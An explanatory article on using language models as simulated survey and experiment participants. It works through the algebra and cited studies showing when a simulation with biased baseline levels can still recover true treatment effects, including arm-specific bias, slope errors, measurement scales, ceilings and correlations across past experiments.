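# Can Experiments on Simulated Participants Recover True Treatment Effects When Their Baseline Levels Are Wrong?

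## Simulated participants, response levels and treatment effects

A simulated participant is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that responds to a survey or experiment in the role of a particular person. A researcher writes a short description of that person, adds a question and records the model's answer. Social scientists call a collection of these answers a silicon sample. Psychologists, economists, sociologists and marketing researchers use silicon samples, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025).

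An ordinary survey measures what people think or do, while an experiment tests what changes their opinions or behavior, for example whether a message raises support for a policy or a higher price deters buyers. Simulated participants can stand in for people in either, and much of the recent interest is in experiments.

### How a simulated experiment runs

Researchers describe the model's role entirely in the prompt, the text they send it. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) includes an example. The three researchers work at the Bank of England, which regularly surveys British households about inflation, and they wanted to see how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 would answer the same questionnaire.

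A standing instruction told the model to pretend to be the person described. The prompt then gave a profile from the real survey of a man aged 16 to 24 in the north of England or Northern Ireland. He was upper-middle class, rented his home, and had A-levels but no degree. He was not working but had an income above £45,000. The next paragraph listed recent price rises, including 17% for food and about 88% for energy. The prompt ended with the survey's question about how prices had changed over the past 12 months, a list of answers running up to "risen by more than 15%", and a request to pick one without explaining.

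The paragraph on prices is the treatment. For the control group, or control arm, the researchers either drop that paragraph or fill it with long-run average inflation rates, and they leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. They repeat this for every profile in the survey sample and turn each answer into a number, the midpoint of the chosen range. An arm's level is the average of its answers.

Simulated response levels depend partly on small choices that have nothing to do with the people being simulated. Models are sensitive to the order of the answer options, so Anesti and colleagues shuffled the list for each respondent. Most researchers collect answers one at a time and reset the model after each set of prompts, according to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), though some now ask for a large batch of respondents in one long prompt. The temperature setting, which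 controls how random the model's answers are, can also change the level. For November 2022, the simulated households put inflation at 10.8% on average with the temperature at zero and at 9.1% with it at 1.5, while real British households averaged about 8.7%.

### Where the practice came from

The term "silicon sampling" comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022). The study used GPT-3, which was trained on internet text, and people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any country. To correct for this, the researchers took descriptions of people from a representative survey and used the model only to generate the answers. They created a silicon counterpart for each human respondent in several American political surveys by writing a first-person backstory covering details such as age, race, income and party.

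In one test, GPT-3 listed four words that describe Democrats or Republicans, as real respondents had done. Then 2,873 people read lists of both kinds and judged who had written them. They attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to humans.

That work only compared responses, and nobody in it received a treatment. Economists came to the idea with experiments in mind. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026; first draft 2023) propose using a language model much as economists use the imaginary rational agent of their theories, by giving it money, information and preferences, putting it in a situation and observing what it does.

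One of their examples adapts a 1986 survey question by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, which asked whether it was fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of the people in the original study called it unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 six political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices ($16, $20, $40 and $100), and collected 100 answers for each combination. The simulated left-wingers always judged the increase to $20 unfair, while conservatives and libertarians objected less. The simulated respondents generally rated larger increases as less fair.

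Varying the price turns the question into an experiment with one arm for each price. The 1986 question used only the $20 price, so it provides a human response level at $20 but no human estimate of how much the verdict shifts between $20 and $100.

### Levels and effects

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose which participants get the treatment. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes the usual form in social science, in which some participants read a text or watch a short video about climate change or vaccines, a control group does not, and the researchers then compare the two groups' opinions.

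The standard way to say what this comparison measures uses potential outcomes. Each participant has two of them: Y(1), the answer she would give after the treatment, and Y(0), the answer she would give without it. The treatment's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe that number, because she either gets the treatment or does not, and one of the two answers never comes into being. The average over the whole population is within reach, though. Writing E for that average,

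average treatment effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

Because assignment to the arms was random, the average outcome in the treated group estimates E[Y(1)], and the average outcome in the control group estimates E[Y(0)]. The treated average minus the control average estimates the average treatment effect, or the treatment effect for short.

Suppose a city council wants to know whether a letter about air quality raises support for a congestion charge, with support measured on a scale from 0 to 100. It runs the experiment on residents and on two language models. The numbers in this example are made up.

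| | Control level | Level with letter | Treatment effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Simulation A | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| Simulation B | 42 | 44 | +2 |

Level bias is the gap between the simulated level and the human level in the same arm. Simulation A has a level bias of 15 points in each arm, so a referendum forecast based on it would be badly wrong, but its estimate of the letter's effect is exactly right. Simulation B has a level bias of at most 2 points in either arm, but it finds only a third of the letter's effect. Accuracy on levels therefore doesn't establish accuracy on the treatment effect, or vice versa.

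Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, make the same distinction between responses and treatment effects. They also point out that researchers usually validate only the responses. Responses are easier to check because any decent survey provides a human benchmark for them, while a benchmark for an effect requires an experiment on people that often nobody has run.

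In the Bank of England study, with the temperature at zero, the simulated households put inflation for February 2023 at 10.8% when the prompt included the price information and at 3.2% when it did not, a treatment effect of 7.6 percentage points. The real survey average was about 8.6%, so the treated level was roughly two points too high. The survey can't be used to check the treatment effect, because every household in it had lived through the same price rises and there was no control group.

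Even when a human experiment is available for comparison, a matching effect can be weak evidence that a simulation works. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reconstructed an experiment on 4,003 Americans whose treatment was a message that 79% of their compatriots think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, played the respondents. Among the human participants, the message raised intentions to speak up about the issue by 0.007 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of answers in the control group). The simulated effect was 0.028, well inside the margin of 0.10 that the researchers had fixed beforehand. But the human effect was so close to zero that a model whose answers did not change in response to the message would also have passed.

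The message did change human participants' beliefs about other Americans' climate norms, by 0.351 standard deviations. The simulated change was 0.065, about a fifth as large. This outcome is a much harder test than the first, because there was a human effect that the simulation could fail to reproduce.

### The same person in both arms

In this study, Shao and colleagues had each simulated respondent answer in both arms, in independent sessions, so nothing carried over from one arm to the other. No experiment on people can do this cleanly, because a participant who sees the control page today and the message next week has already answered the question once and may remember her answer.

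Anesti and colleagues count it among the biggest advantages of the method that each profile can be observed both with and without the treatment. If g(1; x) is the model's answer for profile x with the treatment in the prompt and g(0; x) is its answer without it, the simulated effect for that profile is g(1; x) − g(0; x), and the average over all profiles is the simulated treatment effect. In a human experiment, the treated group may by chance contain more homeowners or more pessimists than the control group, and only a large sample keeps such differences small. In a simulated experiment, the two groups consist of the same profiles. Some randomness remains in the model's answers, and Shao and colleagues averaged two runs per arm for their main outcomes.

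Subtracting the simulated control group's average response from the treatment group's still measures how a paragraph of text changes a model's output. Adding simulated participants makes that estimate more precise but no closer to the effect on people. According to Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a randomised experiment on users identifies the effect by design, while one on a model identifies it only by assumption.

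### Who wants simulated effects

Simulated tests could give Spotify, the music-streaming company, answers in hours. A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and compare what they do, take weeks of real traffic.

Other firms already pay for simulations. Dina's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (2026) reports that Simile, a start-up in Palo Alto, raised $200m in July 2026 at a valuation of $2bn. Simile sells AI stand-ins for real consumers, a commercial version of digital twins, which are simulated participants that each draw on detailed data about one real person. The pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of them to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, and Deloitte is also a client. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), a Chinese account of the industry, reports that McDonald's and the accounting firm EY use Aaru, a competitor. It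 also describes companies changing a price or a policy inside the simulation to see how the simulated population reacts.

These customers mostly want to know the effect of a change. A pharmacy chain can look up how many of its patients collect their repeat prescriptions, but not how many more would do so after a different reminder. Similarly, a shop knows its sales at today's price but not at a new one, and a ministry may have a poll on its policy without knowing which of three draft messages would work best. They already have the level or can buy it cheaply, but without simulated participants they would need to run an experiment to measure the effect.

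Academic researchers tend to propose more modest uses for simulations. Horton and colleagues see pilots as the most obvious one. Before running a study on people, researchers can try many versions of it on a model, check whether the wording of a question matters, and estimate how many human participants they will need. Their own simulations took minutes and cost almost nothing. Luke Hewitt, a Stanford researcher whom Miller interviewed, would simulate any new study on climate attitudes or trust in vaccines before fielding it, and use the result to supplement intuition. A pilot can still be useful with a fair amount of error, but a company that skips the human experiment needs the simulated effect to be at least accurate enough to pick the better message or price.

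Simulated response levels are often wrong, as they were for the British households. Simulation A in the council's example also had the wrong levels, but it still recovered the treatment effect because its error was the same in both arms and cancelled when one was subtracted from the other. Can real simulations with wrong baselines also recover the treatment effect that people would show, and can anyone tell that they have without running the experiment on people?

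## Why a constant bias cancels, and what must hold for it to do so

Simulation A put support for the congestion charge 15 points too high in both arms, and its estimate of the letter's effect was still right. The algebra behind this is short. Let H₀ and H₁ be the average human responses without and with the treatment, and S₀ and S₁ the simulated averages. The level biases are B₀ = S₀ − H₀ and B₁ = S₁ − H₁, so S₀ = H₀ + B₀ and S₁ = H₁ + B₁. Subtracting the control arm from the treated arm gives

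S₁ − S₀ = (H₁ − H₀) + (B₁ − B₀).

The simulated effect equals the human effect plus the treated arm's level bias (B₁) minus the control arm's (B₀). This identity follows from the definitions, so it holds for every simulation, however inaccurate. A researcher who reads the simulated effect as the human effect assumes that B₁ − B₀ is zero, meaning that the bias is the same in both arms.

The council's letter moved residents from 40 to 46. Here are three simulations of it, again with made-up numbers:

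| Control level | Level with letter | Control bias | Bias with letter | Simulated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 61 | +15 | +15 | +6 |
| 55 | 65 | +15 | +19 | +10 |
| 39 | 47 | −1 | +1 | +8 |

The simulation with levels of 55 and 65 has the same control level as Simulation A (top row), so a comparison with an ordinary opinion poll would show the two to be equally wrong, yet it overstates the effect by two-thirds. The simulation with levels of 39 and 47 would pass almost any check against a poll because it misses each level by only one point. But the errors are in opposite directions, so they add up and make the effect a third too large.

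*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in general terms. Suppose a model's error averages +δ/2 in one group and −δ/2 in another group of the same size. The average error over everyone is then zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ. In the bottom row of the table, δ is 2, which is negligible relative to a level of 46 but large relative to an effect of 6.

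Economists have known versions of this result for decades. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, state it for regressions in which a model's output replaces the outcome the researcher wanted to measure. The estimated coefficients equal the true ones plus the coefficients from regressing the model's errors on the same explanatory variables. If the only explanatory variable is a treatment indicator, its coefficient in that second regression is B₁ − B₀.

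High overall accuracy offers little protection against a biased effect estimate. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) generated 10,000 artificial patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0. Three artificial annotators then labelled the records. One got 93.6% of the labels right, but it missed 25% of the side effects among treated patients and only 1% among the others, and its labels gave an effect of 0.37. Another had nearly the same accuracy, 93.8%, but most of its misses were in the control group, and its labels gave 1.43. The third was right only 85% of the time, but it made its mistakes at random, and its estimate of 0.62 was closer to the truth than either of the others. The annotators were labelling text rather than playing a person, but the arithmetic of the errors is the same.

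Yang and Wang also found the problem in real data, from a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American first- and second-graders. Human raters' scores of the children's essays gave an effect size of 0.44, while scores from eight language models gave estimates from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

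### Perkowski's model of a digital twin

The identity shows which two quantities have to be equal, but it is silent on where they come from. Yeshiva University's Patryk Perkowski, whose research includes causal inference, splits the bias into parts in *When can we trust experiments on digital twins?* (2025). Hullman and colleagues restate the model. It starts with the human response of person i in arm Z, where Z is 1 for treatment and 0 for control:

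Y_i(Z) = θ_i + τZ + ε_i(Z).

Here θ_i stands for the person's stable characteristics, τ for the treatment effect, which the model takes to be the same for everyone, and ε_i(Z) for noise that averages out to zero. The person's digital twin gives this response plus three kinds of error:

Ŷ_i(Z) = Y_i(Z) + η_i + β_Z + ξ_i(Z).

The person-specific bias η_i is the twin's habitual error about this person, with or without the treatment. The arm-specific bias β_Z comes from the text of the arm and hits every twin in it equally, and ξ_i(Z) is more noise with an average of zero. Subtracting the twin's control response from its treated response gives

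Ŷ_i(1) − Ŷ_i(0) = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) + (β₁ − β₀) + ξ_i(1) − ξ_i(0).

The term η_i appears in both responses, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Averaging over many people removes the noise and leaves τ + (β₁ − β₀). The simulation therefore recovers the treatment effect if and only if its bias is the same in both arms (β₁ = β₀), a condition Perkowski calls the treatment-invariant simulation assumption. The biases do not have to be small, and both could be 30 points.

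The bias can differ from person to person and still cancel. One resident's twin might be 25 points too favourable to the congestion charge and her neighbour's 5 points too hostile, and the errors might be largest for pensioners or follow party lines. These differences don't change the estimated effect, provided that each twin's error is the same with the letter as without it. Because every profile appears in both arms, the person-specific biases cancel exactly, not just on average.

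When the treatment effect differs between people, the remaining noise must also average zero among people with the same characteristics, according to Hullman and colleagues. Suppose the letter moves young residents by 10 points and older ones by 2, while every twin moves by 6. The twins' errors in the letter arm then depend on age, so they are not just noise. The model also assumes that the twin plays the same person in both arms, but *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that a treatment in the prompt can change who that person is.

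Whether β₁ = β₀ is plausible depends on what causes the bias. If the model overstates residents' support for environmental policies in general, it may well do so in both arms. But only one of the two prompts contains the letter, and some of the error may come from it. Many real residents would skim the letter or throw it away, while the twin always has the full text in its prompt. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Validating language models as study participants* mentions another cause, which is that models can be more accurate on scenarios closer to their training data. This could also make the bias differ between arms, because a standard polling question about congestion charges has probably appeared online thousands of times, while the letter is newly drafted.

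Errors that depend on the treatment also occur outside language models. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-examined an algorithm that helped to select American patients for an intensive care-management programme and used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. Among patients outside the programme, 37% of those with low need had high costs, and 39% of those with high need had low costs. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 64% and 13%. The pattern fits the closer supervision of enrolled patients, which raises their costs whatever their need.

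Suppose half the patients in each group truly have high need, so the programme has no effect on need. With these error rates, the cost records would flag 49% of the patients outside the programme and about 76% of those in it. An analyst comparing the two groups would estimate an effect of about 27 percentage points, when the true effect is zero.

### When the two kinds of bias multiply

Perkowski also considers a version in which the person-specific and arm-specific biases do not simply add up:

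Ŷ_i(Z) = Y_i(Z) + η_i β_Z + ξ_i(Z).

An arm's text might, for example, exaggerate whatever the model already gets wrong about a person. The error in the estimated effect is now the average of η_i(β₁ − β₀). Hullman and colleagues report that the treatment-invariant simulation assumption no longer suffices here and that the researcher additionally needs

E[η_i(β₁ − β₀)] = 0,

the interaction-invariant simulation assumption.

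That can't be quite right with the model written this way, because the old assumption that β₁ = β₀ is still enough. It makes the bracket zero for everybody, so the product with η_i is also zero, whatever η_i is. Because β₁ and β₀ are the same for all twins, the average equals E[η_i] × (β₁ − β₀), which is zero if the arm biases are equal or if the person-specific biases average to zero. The new condition is therefore weaker than the old one, since in the second case it also admits simulations that favour one arm.

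In that extra case, the simulation can get the average effect right while getting every resident's effect wrong. Suppose η_i is +2 for half the residents and −2 for the other half, and β₁ − β₀ is 3. The estimated effect is then 6 points too high for the first half and 6 points too low for the second. If the true effect is 6 for everyone, the simulation gives 12 for the first half and 0 for the second, which average to the correct 6.

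The condition does require something more if the arm bias varies from person to person, which may be the situation Perkowski has in mind. The estimated effect can then be wrong even when the arm biases are equal on average. Suppose the letter raises the arm bias by 3 for half of the twins and lowers it by 3 for the rest, so the average change is zero. If the personal bias η_i is 2 in the first half and 1 in the second, the errors are +6 and −3, and the estimated effect is 1.5 points too high. The interaction-invariant assumption rules this out by requiring the change in arm bias to be uncorrelated with the size of the personal bias.

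### The general condition

Ludwig and colleagues derive a requirement that applies to many statistics besides treatment effects. Many statistics are defined as the number that makes some population average equal zero. For instance, the mean μ of a set of responses Y is the number for which Y − μ averages zero. Econometricians call such an equation a moment condition, and regression coefficients and treatment effects have moment conditions too. A researcher can replace human responses with a model's output if doing so leaves the relevant average unchanged for every value the unknown number might take.

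The treatment effect τ is the treated mean minus the control mean. Replacing the human means with simulated ones changes this difference by B₁ − B₀, the bias in the treated mean minus the bias in the control mean. The difference therefore stays the same exactly when the bias is the same in both arms. Recovering the levels as well requires both biases to be zero.

Ludwig and colleagues also conclude that to use a model for any estimate in any setting without further checks, a researcher would have to know that it reproduces the human measurement everywhere with no error. Knowing that the errors are small is not enough, because they could still vary in ways that bias the estimate. If every arm average is within 3 points of the human one, the estimated effect can still be off by as much as 6 points, so the letter's true effect of 6 points could appear as anything from 0 to 12.

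A researcher planning a single experiment does not need to meet this strict standard. She only needs B₁ to equal B₀ for her treatment and outcome. But the result does mean that a model's accuracy on other tasks is not enough by itself to show that they are equal, and it is even weaker evidence if the model saw the published results of those tasks in training. Ludwig and colleagues want researchers to collect some human responses and use them to correct the simulated ones.

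### Stretched and shrunken differences

A constant bias amounts to saying that the simulated level is the human level plus a fixed number. A slightly more general simulation also multiplies:

simulated = a + c × human.

The simulated effect is then (a + cH₁) − (a + cH₀) = c(H₁ − H₀). The constant a cancels, as before, but the slope c remains. If c is 0.5, the simulated effect is half the human effect, and if c is 1.5, it is one and a half times as large. In the identity, B₁ − B₀ equals (c − 1) times the human effect, so a slope error is a bias that differs between arms and grows with the size of the effect.

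For a yes/no outcome, a slope error can arise even when mistakes are equally common in every arm. In the error model of Guerdan and colleagues, a share α of true noes are recorded as yeses and a share β of true yeses are recorded as noes (this β is unrelated to Perkowski's). If α and β are the same in every arm, the recorded share of yeses is α + (1 − α − β) × the true share, which is the formula above with a = α and c = 1 − α − β.

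Yang and Wang's random annotator, which flipped 15% of all labels, is an example with a = 0.15 and c = 0.7. If a simulation did the same to residents' votes, true support of 40% would come out as 43% and support of 46% as 47.2%, shrinking the effect from 6 points to 4.2. The error rate is the same in both arms, but the bias is 3 points in the control arm and 1.2 in the letter arm, because the treatment changes how many yes and no votes there are to flip.

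Slope errors are milder than other arm-dependent biases. An intervention that has no effect on people also has none in the simulation, and if c is positive, the simulated effect has the right sign. A ministry comparing three draft messages would still rank them correctly if c is the same for all three, but the ranking can be wrong if c is larger for one style of message than for another. Even with a correct ranking, the ministry would not know whether the best message is worth the postage, because that depends on the size of the effect.

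An accurate simulated control level is no evidence against a slope error. Suppose a = 20 and c = 0.5. If the human control level is 40, the simulated level is 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40, which matches exactly. The letter then raises the level among residents by 6 points, to 46, but raises the simulated level by only 3, to 43, so the simulation shows half the true effect.

### Points, lift and odds

Whether a bias is constant also depends on the units. Suppose a treatment raises the share of people who buy a product from 40% to 50%, and in the simulation the share goes from 60% to 70%. The bias is 20 percentage points in both arms, and the effect is 10 points in both the real and simulated populations.

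Marketers often report relative lift instead, which is the increase as a percentage of the starting level. It is 10/40, or 25%, among the humans and 10/60, or about 17%, in the simulation. Statisticians who analyse yes/no outcomes tend to use log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of yes to no answers. On this scale, the effect is 0.41 among the humans and 0.44 in the simulation.

| | Control | Treated | Percentage points | Relative lift | Log odds |
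| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 40% | 50% | +10 | +25% | +0.41 |
| Simulation | 60% | 70% | +10 | +17% | +0.44 |

The simulated effect is correct in percentage points, too low in relative lift and slightly too high in log odds. None of these units is the correct one. If the bias were constant in log odds, the simulated share would rise from 60% to 69.2%, and the effect in points would be a little too small. Relative lift is correct only if the bias multiplies both levels by the same factor, as it would if the simulated shares were 60% and 75%.

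In the middle of the scale these discrepancies are modest, apart from the one in lift. They become very large for rare events, which much of online commerce depends on. Suppose a new headline raises the share of readers who click from 2% to 3%, and a simulation with a constant bias of 20 points shows a rise from 22% to 23%. The lift falls from 50% to under 5%, and the effect in log odds falls to about a seventh of the human one. Anyone who claims that the bias cancels therefore has to specify the scale, and a company that plans to apply the result as a lift should check that the ratio of simulated to human rates is constant. But if the bias is constant on any one of these scales, the simulated effect has the right sign on all of them.

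### Ceilings

Response scales have a minimum and a maximum, and a large constant bias can push simulated responses close to one of them. If the council's simulated residents averaged 97 out of 100 without the letter, the letter could raise their average by at most 3 points, so the simulation could not show a 6-point gain.

A ceiling can shrink the simulated effect even when the average is well below it. Suppose half of the simulated residents answer 100, the top of the scale, and the other half answer 70, for an average of 85. A letter that adds 6 points to every answer below the ceiling raises the lower half to 76 and the average to 88, so the simulated effect is 3 points instead of 6. The Bank of England's questionnaire also has a ceiling, because its highest answer is that prices have risen by more than 15%. A simulated household that already chooses this answer cannot give a higher one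 after worse news about prices.

Floors do the same at the bottom of the scale. A ceiling can also limit the effect among the human participants rather than the simulated ones. If nearly all patients already collect their prescriptions, a reminder can do little for them, but it may appear to work well in a simulation where only 70% collect them at baseline. In all of these cases the wrong level causes the wrong effect, so the level matters even to someone who only wants the difference. Treating levels and effects as separate questions works best for outcomes in the middle of a long scale.

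### Too little spread

Researchers often divide a treatment effect by the standard deviation of the responses to compare outcomes measured in different units. The result then also depends on how much the simulated responses vary, which plays no part in the identity. Hullman and colleagues report that several studies have found less variation in language models' responses than in people's, and point out that this affects standardised effects and tests of statistical significance.

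Suppose the residents' answers have a standard deviation of 20 and the simulated ones a standard deviation of 10. If the letter adds 6 points in both, the standardised effect is 0.3 for people and 0.6 in the simulation. With 200 respondents per arm, the human effect is 3 times its standard error and the simulated effect 6 times. The simulation therefore overstates both the standardised effect and the strength of the evidence, even though its raw difference is exactly right. Researchers can easily avoid the first error by reporting the raw difference or dividing it by the standard deviation of human answers, which an ordinary survey can supply. The significance test has no such remedy, because it reflects variation among the model's answers rather than people's.

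Standardising can also help. If simulated = a + c × human holds for every individual answer, c multiplies both the effect and the standard deviation, so it cancels when the effect is divided by the standard deviation. For example, if c is 0.5, a human effect of 6 with a standard deviation of 20 becomes a simulated effect of 3 with a standard deviation of 10, and the standardised effect is 0.3 in both cases. But dividing by the simulated standard deviation can make an estimate better or worse, depending on why that standard deviation is too small. A researcher can't tell which without human data from both arms.

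### Effects within subgroups

A simulation that gets the average effect right may still get the effect wrong for everyone in the population. The letter really moves young residents by 10 points and older ones by 2, so if the two groups are equal in size, the twins that all move by 6 points give the correct average. But the difference in bias between the arms is −4 for the young and +4 for the old, and these errors cancel only when the groups are averaged together. A council that wanted to post the letter only to the households it would sway most could not use this simulation to choose them.

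The identity applies to any group of people, so each group that a researcher reports separately, such as young residents, must have the same bias in both arms. The condition for the whole population is easier to satisfy, because errors in different groups can offset each other. Hullman and colleagues note that models can be less accurate about older people, historically disadvantaged groups and others who are underrepresented or misrepresented on the internet. A larger level bias for older people would not distort their estimated treatment effect if it were the same in both arms. But when a model has little text about how a group thinks, it is hard to see why it would predict the group's response to a letter more accurately than the group's baseline views.

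### What convenience samples suggest

Social scientists have long relied on a version of the cancellation argument in experiments on people. Many experiments use convenience samples, such as students or workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers are younger and more liberal than the American public, so a poll of them would be a poor guide to public opinion. But *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) compared 20 experiments on Mechanical Turk with the same experiments on a representative sample of the population and found considerable similarity between many of the effects.

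*Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates across Samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) looked for the reason in 27 pairs of original studies and replications, with over 100,000 responses in all. The treatments mostly had similar effects on different kinds of people. If a message moves the young and the old, or liberals and conservatives, by about the same amount, the average effect hardly depends on how many of each are in the sample.

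This is encouraging in one respect, because it suggests that for many treatments of this kind, researchers need not worry much about getting the mix of simulated profiles exactly right. Having too many graduates would harm a panel of twins no more than it would a panel of people.

But the precedent covers only errors in who takes part. Participants on Mechanical Turk are people, so the average effect in such a sample is an average of true human effects with the wrong weights. If the weights matter, a researcher who knows the population can often adjust them. A simulated average contains no human effects to reweight. Even if people respond alike to a message, a language model may not respond as they do. In Perkowski's notation, the convenience-sample studies are about differences in θ_i, and the open question for simulations is whether β₁ = β₀. Answering it takes the same sort of work that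 Mullinix and Coppock did, this time pairing many simulated experiments with human ones.

### Why control-arm data cannot test the condition

The human data that companies and researchers already have, such as current sales or an existing poll, come mostly from the control arm and can be used to measure B₀. Finding the error in the simulated effect, B₁ − B₀, also requires B₁. B₁ is the simulated level with the letter minus the level residents would have reached if they had received it, and nobody has observed that second level.

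Suppose a perfect poll puts support for the council's proposal at 40 without the letter, while the simulation puts it at 55 without the letter and 61 with it. B₀ is then 15. If B₁ is also 15, the letter would raise residents' support to 46. If B₁ is 21, the letter would have no effect, and if B₁ is 25, it would lower support to 36. The poll is equally compatible with all three cases. Interviewing ten times as many residents in an ordinary poll would make the estimate of B₀ more precise but would provide no information about B₁.

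Adjusting the simulation until its control level matches the poll doesn't help either. Lowering both arms by 15 points leaves the simulated effect at 6. Rewriting the prompt until the model gives 40 may move the simulated effect closer to the true one or further from it, and we can't tell which from the poll. The simulation with a = 20 and c = 0.5 matched the control level exactly but produced only half the true effect.

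Researchers can check for errors by varying the simulation. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines from 2019 as good or bad news for a company, using nine prompts for each model, and then related the labels to the company's stock returns. The estimates differed in size and direction, so at least some of them must be wrong. Agreement would have been weaker evidence that the estimates were right, because models learn from overlapping text and can make the same mistakes. Forty-five simulations that all give the letter an effect of 6 may all have the same nonzero B₁ − B₀.

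Human data from both arms test the condition for the average effect, but not for every quantity that researchers derive from a digital twin's pair of answers. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) proposes separating the quantities that data can support from those that still rest on assumptions. The average effect can belong to the first group because each arm's simulated average can be compared with a human one, but there is no such comparison for the effect on one particular resident.

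A council with human data from both arms has already run the experiment that the simulation was supposed to replace. Spotify's researchers reach the same problem using an idea from biostatistics, the surrogate endpoint, which is a quick measurement that stands in for a slow one, as blood pressure may stand in for strokes. They treat the model's answer as a surrogate for the user's and conclude that the case for relying on it is weakest for new treatments that no user has yet seen, which is where it would save the most. For those treatments, the available evidence comes from past experiments on other treatments, where B₁ − B₀ can be calculated because people took part in both arms. How well that evidence applies to a new treatment depends on how much B₁ − B₀ varies from one experiment to the next.

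## Two archives of past experiments: 70 US surveys and 156 psychology and management studies

Two research teams have simulated large sets of past experiments, so simulated and human effects can be compared across hundreds of treatments. One set consists of 70 surveys of the American public, and the other of 156 studies from psychology and management journals. In both sets, the simulated effects were mostly in the same direction as the human ones but too large.

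### Seventy surveys of the American public

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published the survey study in *Nature* in 2026. Their archive contains 469 treatment effects from 70 experiments with 119,330 participants. Every experiment had a nationally representative sample, and the researchers who ran it preregistered their plans before they had the data. They therefore had less room to report only the comparisons that came out large, which makes the human effects a better target than most published findings.

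According to a commentary by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, the team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, along with the experimental messages and survey questions, and asked how those people would respond. The team then calculated the simulated treatment effect by comparing responses across arms, rather than asking GPT-4 to predict the effect, so any bias that was the same in every arm cancelled out.

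The simulated effects correlated strongly with the human ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different version of the archive in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 working paper that preceded the *Nature* article. In the *Nature* study, the simulation was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts of the same results. Bickley reports that combining the two was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that the model and the human forecasters made partly different mistakes.

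GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. It systematically overstated them, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. Its accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups but somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

The team also simulated 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions against each other, with 606 effects in total. Correlations were lower for these studies, although pooled expert forecasts were no better than the simulations.

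### What a correlation across effects shows

Suppose there are several treatments, numbered j, with human effects h_j and simulated effects s_j. The correlation between the two is

r = Σ(h_j − h̄)(s_j − s̄) / √[Σ(h_j − h̄)² × Σ(s_j − s̄)²],

where h̄ and s̄ are the average effects. If every simulated effect doubles, the top and the bottom of the fraction both double, and r stays the same. Any other positive factor also cancels, so r cannot detect a slope error (a stretching or shrinking of differences) that all the treatments share. Nor can it detect a fixed amount added to every simulated effect, because s̄ rises by the same amount. A simulation that makes every treatment look 3 points better than it is could still have a correlation of 1.

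A high correlation means that the simulation puts most pairs of treatments in the right order. If the human and simulated effects are jointly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.85 implies that the simulation ranks about 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

For example, suppose the city council has five draft letters about the congestion charge. The table gives each letter's effect on residents' support, in points, and its effect in each of two simulations. All the numbers are made up.

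| Subject of letter | Residents | Doubled simulation | Doubled ÷ 2 | Uneven simulation | Uneven ÷ 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air quality | +6 | +12 | +6 | +8 | +4 |
| Children's health | +4 | +8 | +4 | +9 | +4.5 |
| Better buses | +3 | +6 | +3 | +4 | +2 |
| Traffic delays | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Climate target | −1 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |

The doubled simulation ranks all five letters correctly, and its correlation with the human effects is 1. But if a letter is worth the postage only when it gains at least 5 points, the council would approve three letters based on this simulation, when only the one about air quality actually gains that much. Dividing every simulated effect by 2 removes the error.

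The uneven simulation also doubles the average effect, and its correlation is 0.91, which most researchers would consider very good. Dividing by 2 corrects the average, to 2.4 points, but dividing by a positive number can't change the order of the letters, reverse a sign or turn a nonzero effect into zero. The letter about children's health therefore still ranks above the one about air quality, the one about traffic delays still appears to work when it doesn't, and the climate letter still appears to help a little when it actually reduces support. None of the rescaled effects reaches 5 points, so the council would post nothing and miss a gain of 6 points.

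To estimate the factor, the council also needs human results from both arms of earlier experiments. GPT-4's factor of about two comes from American survey experiments and may not apply to another model or another kind of treatment. For headlines on a news site, the simulated effects are too small, so dividing them would increase the error.

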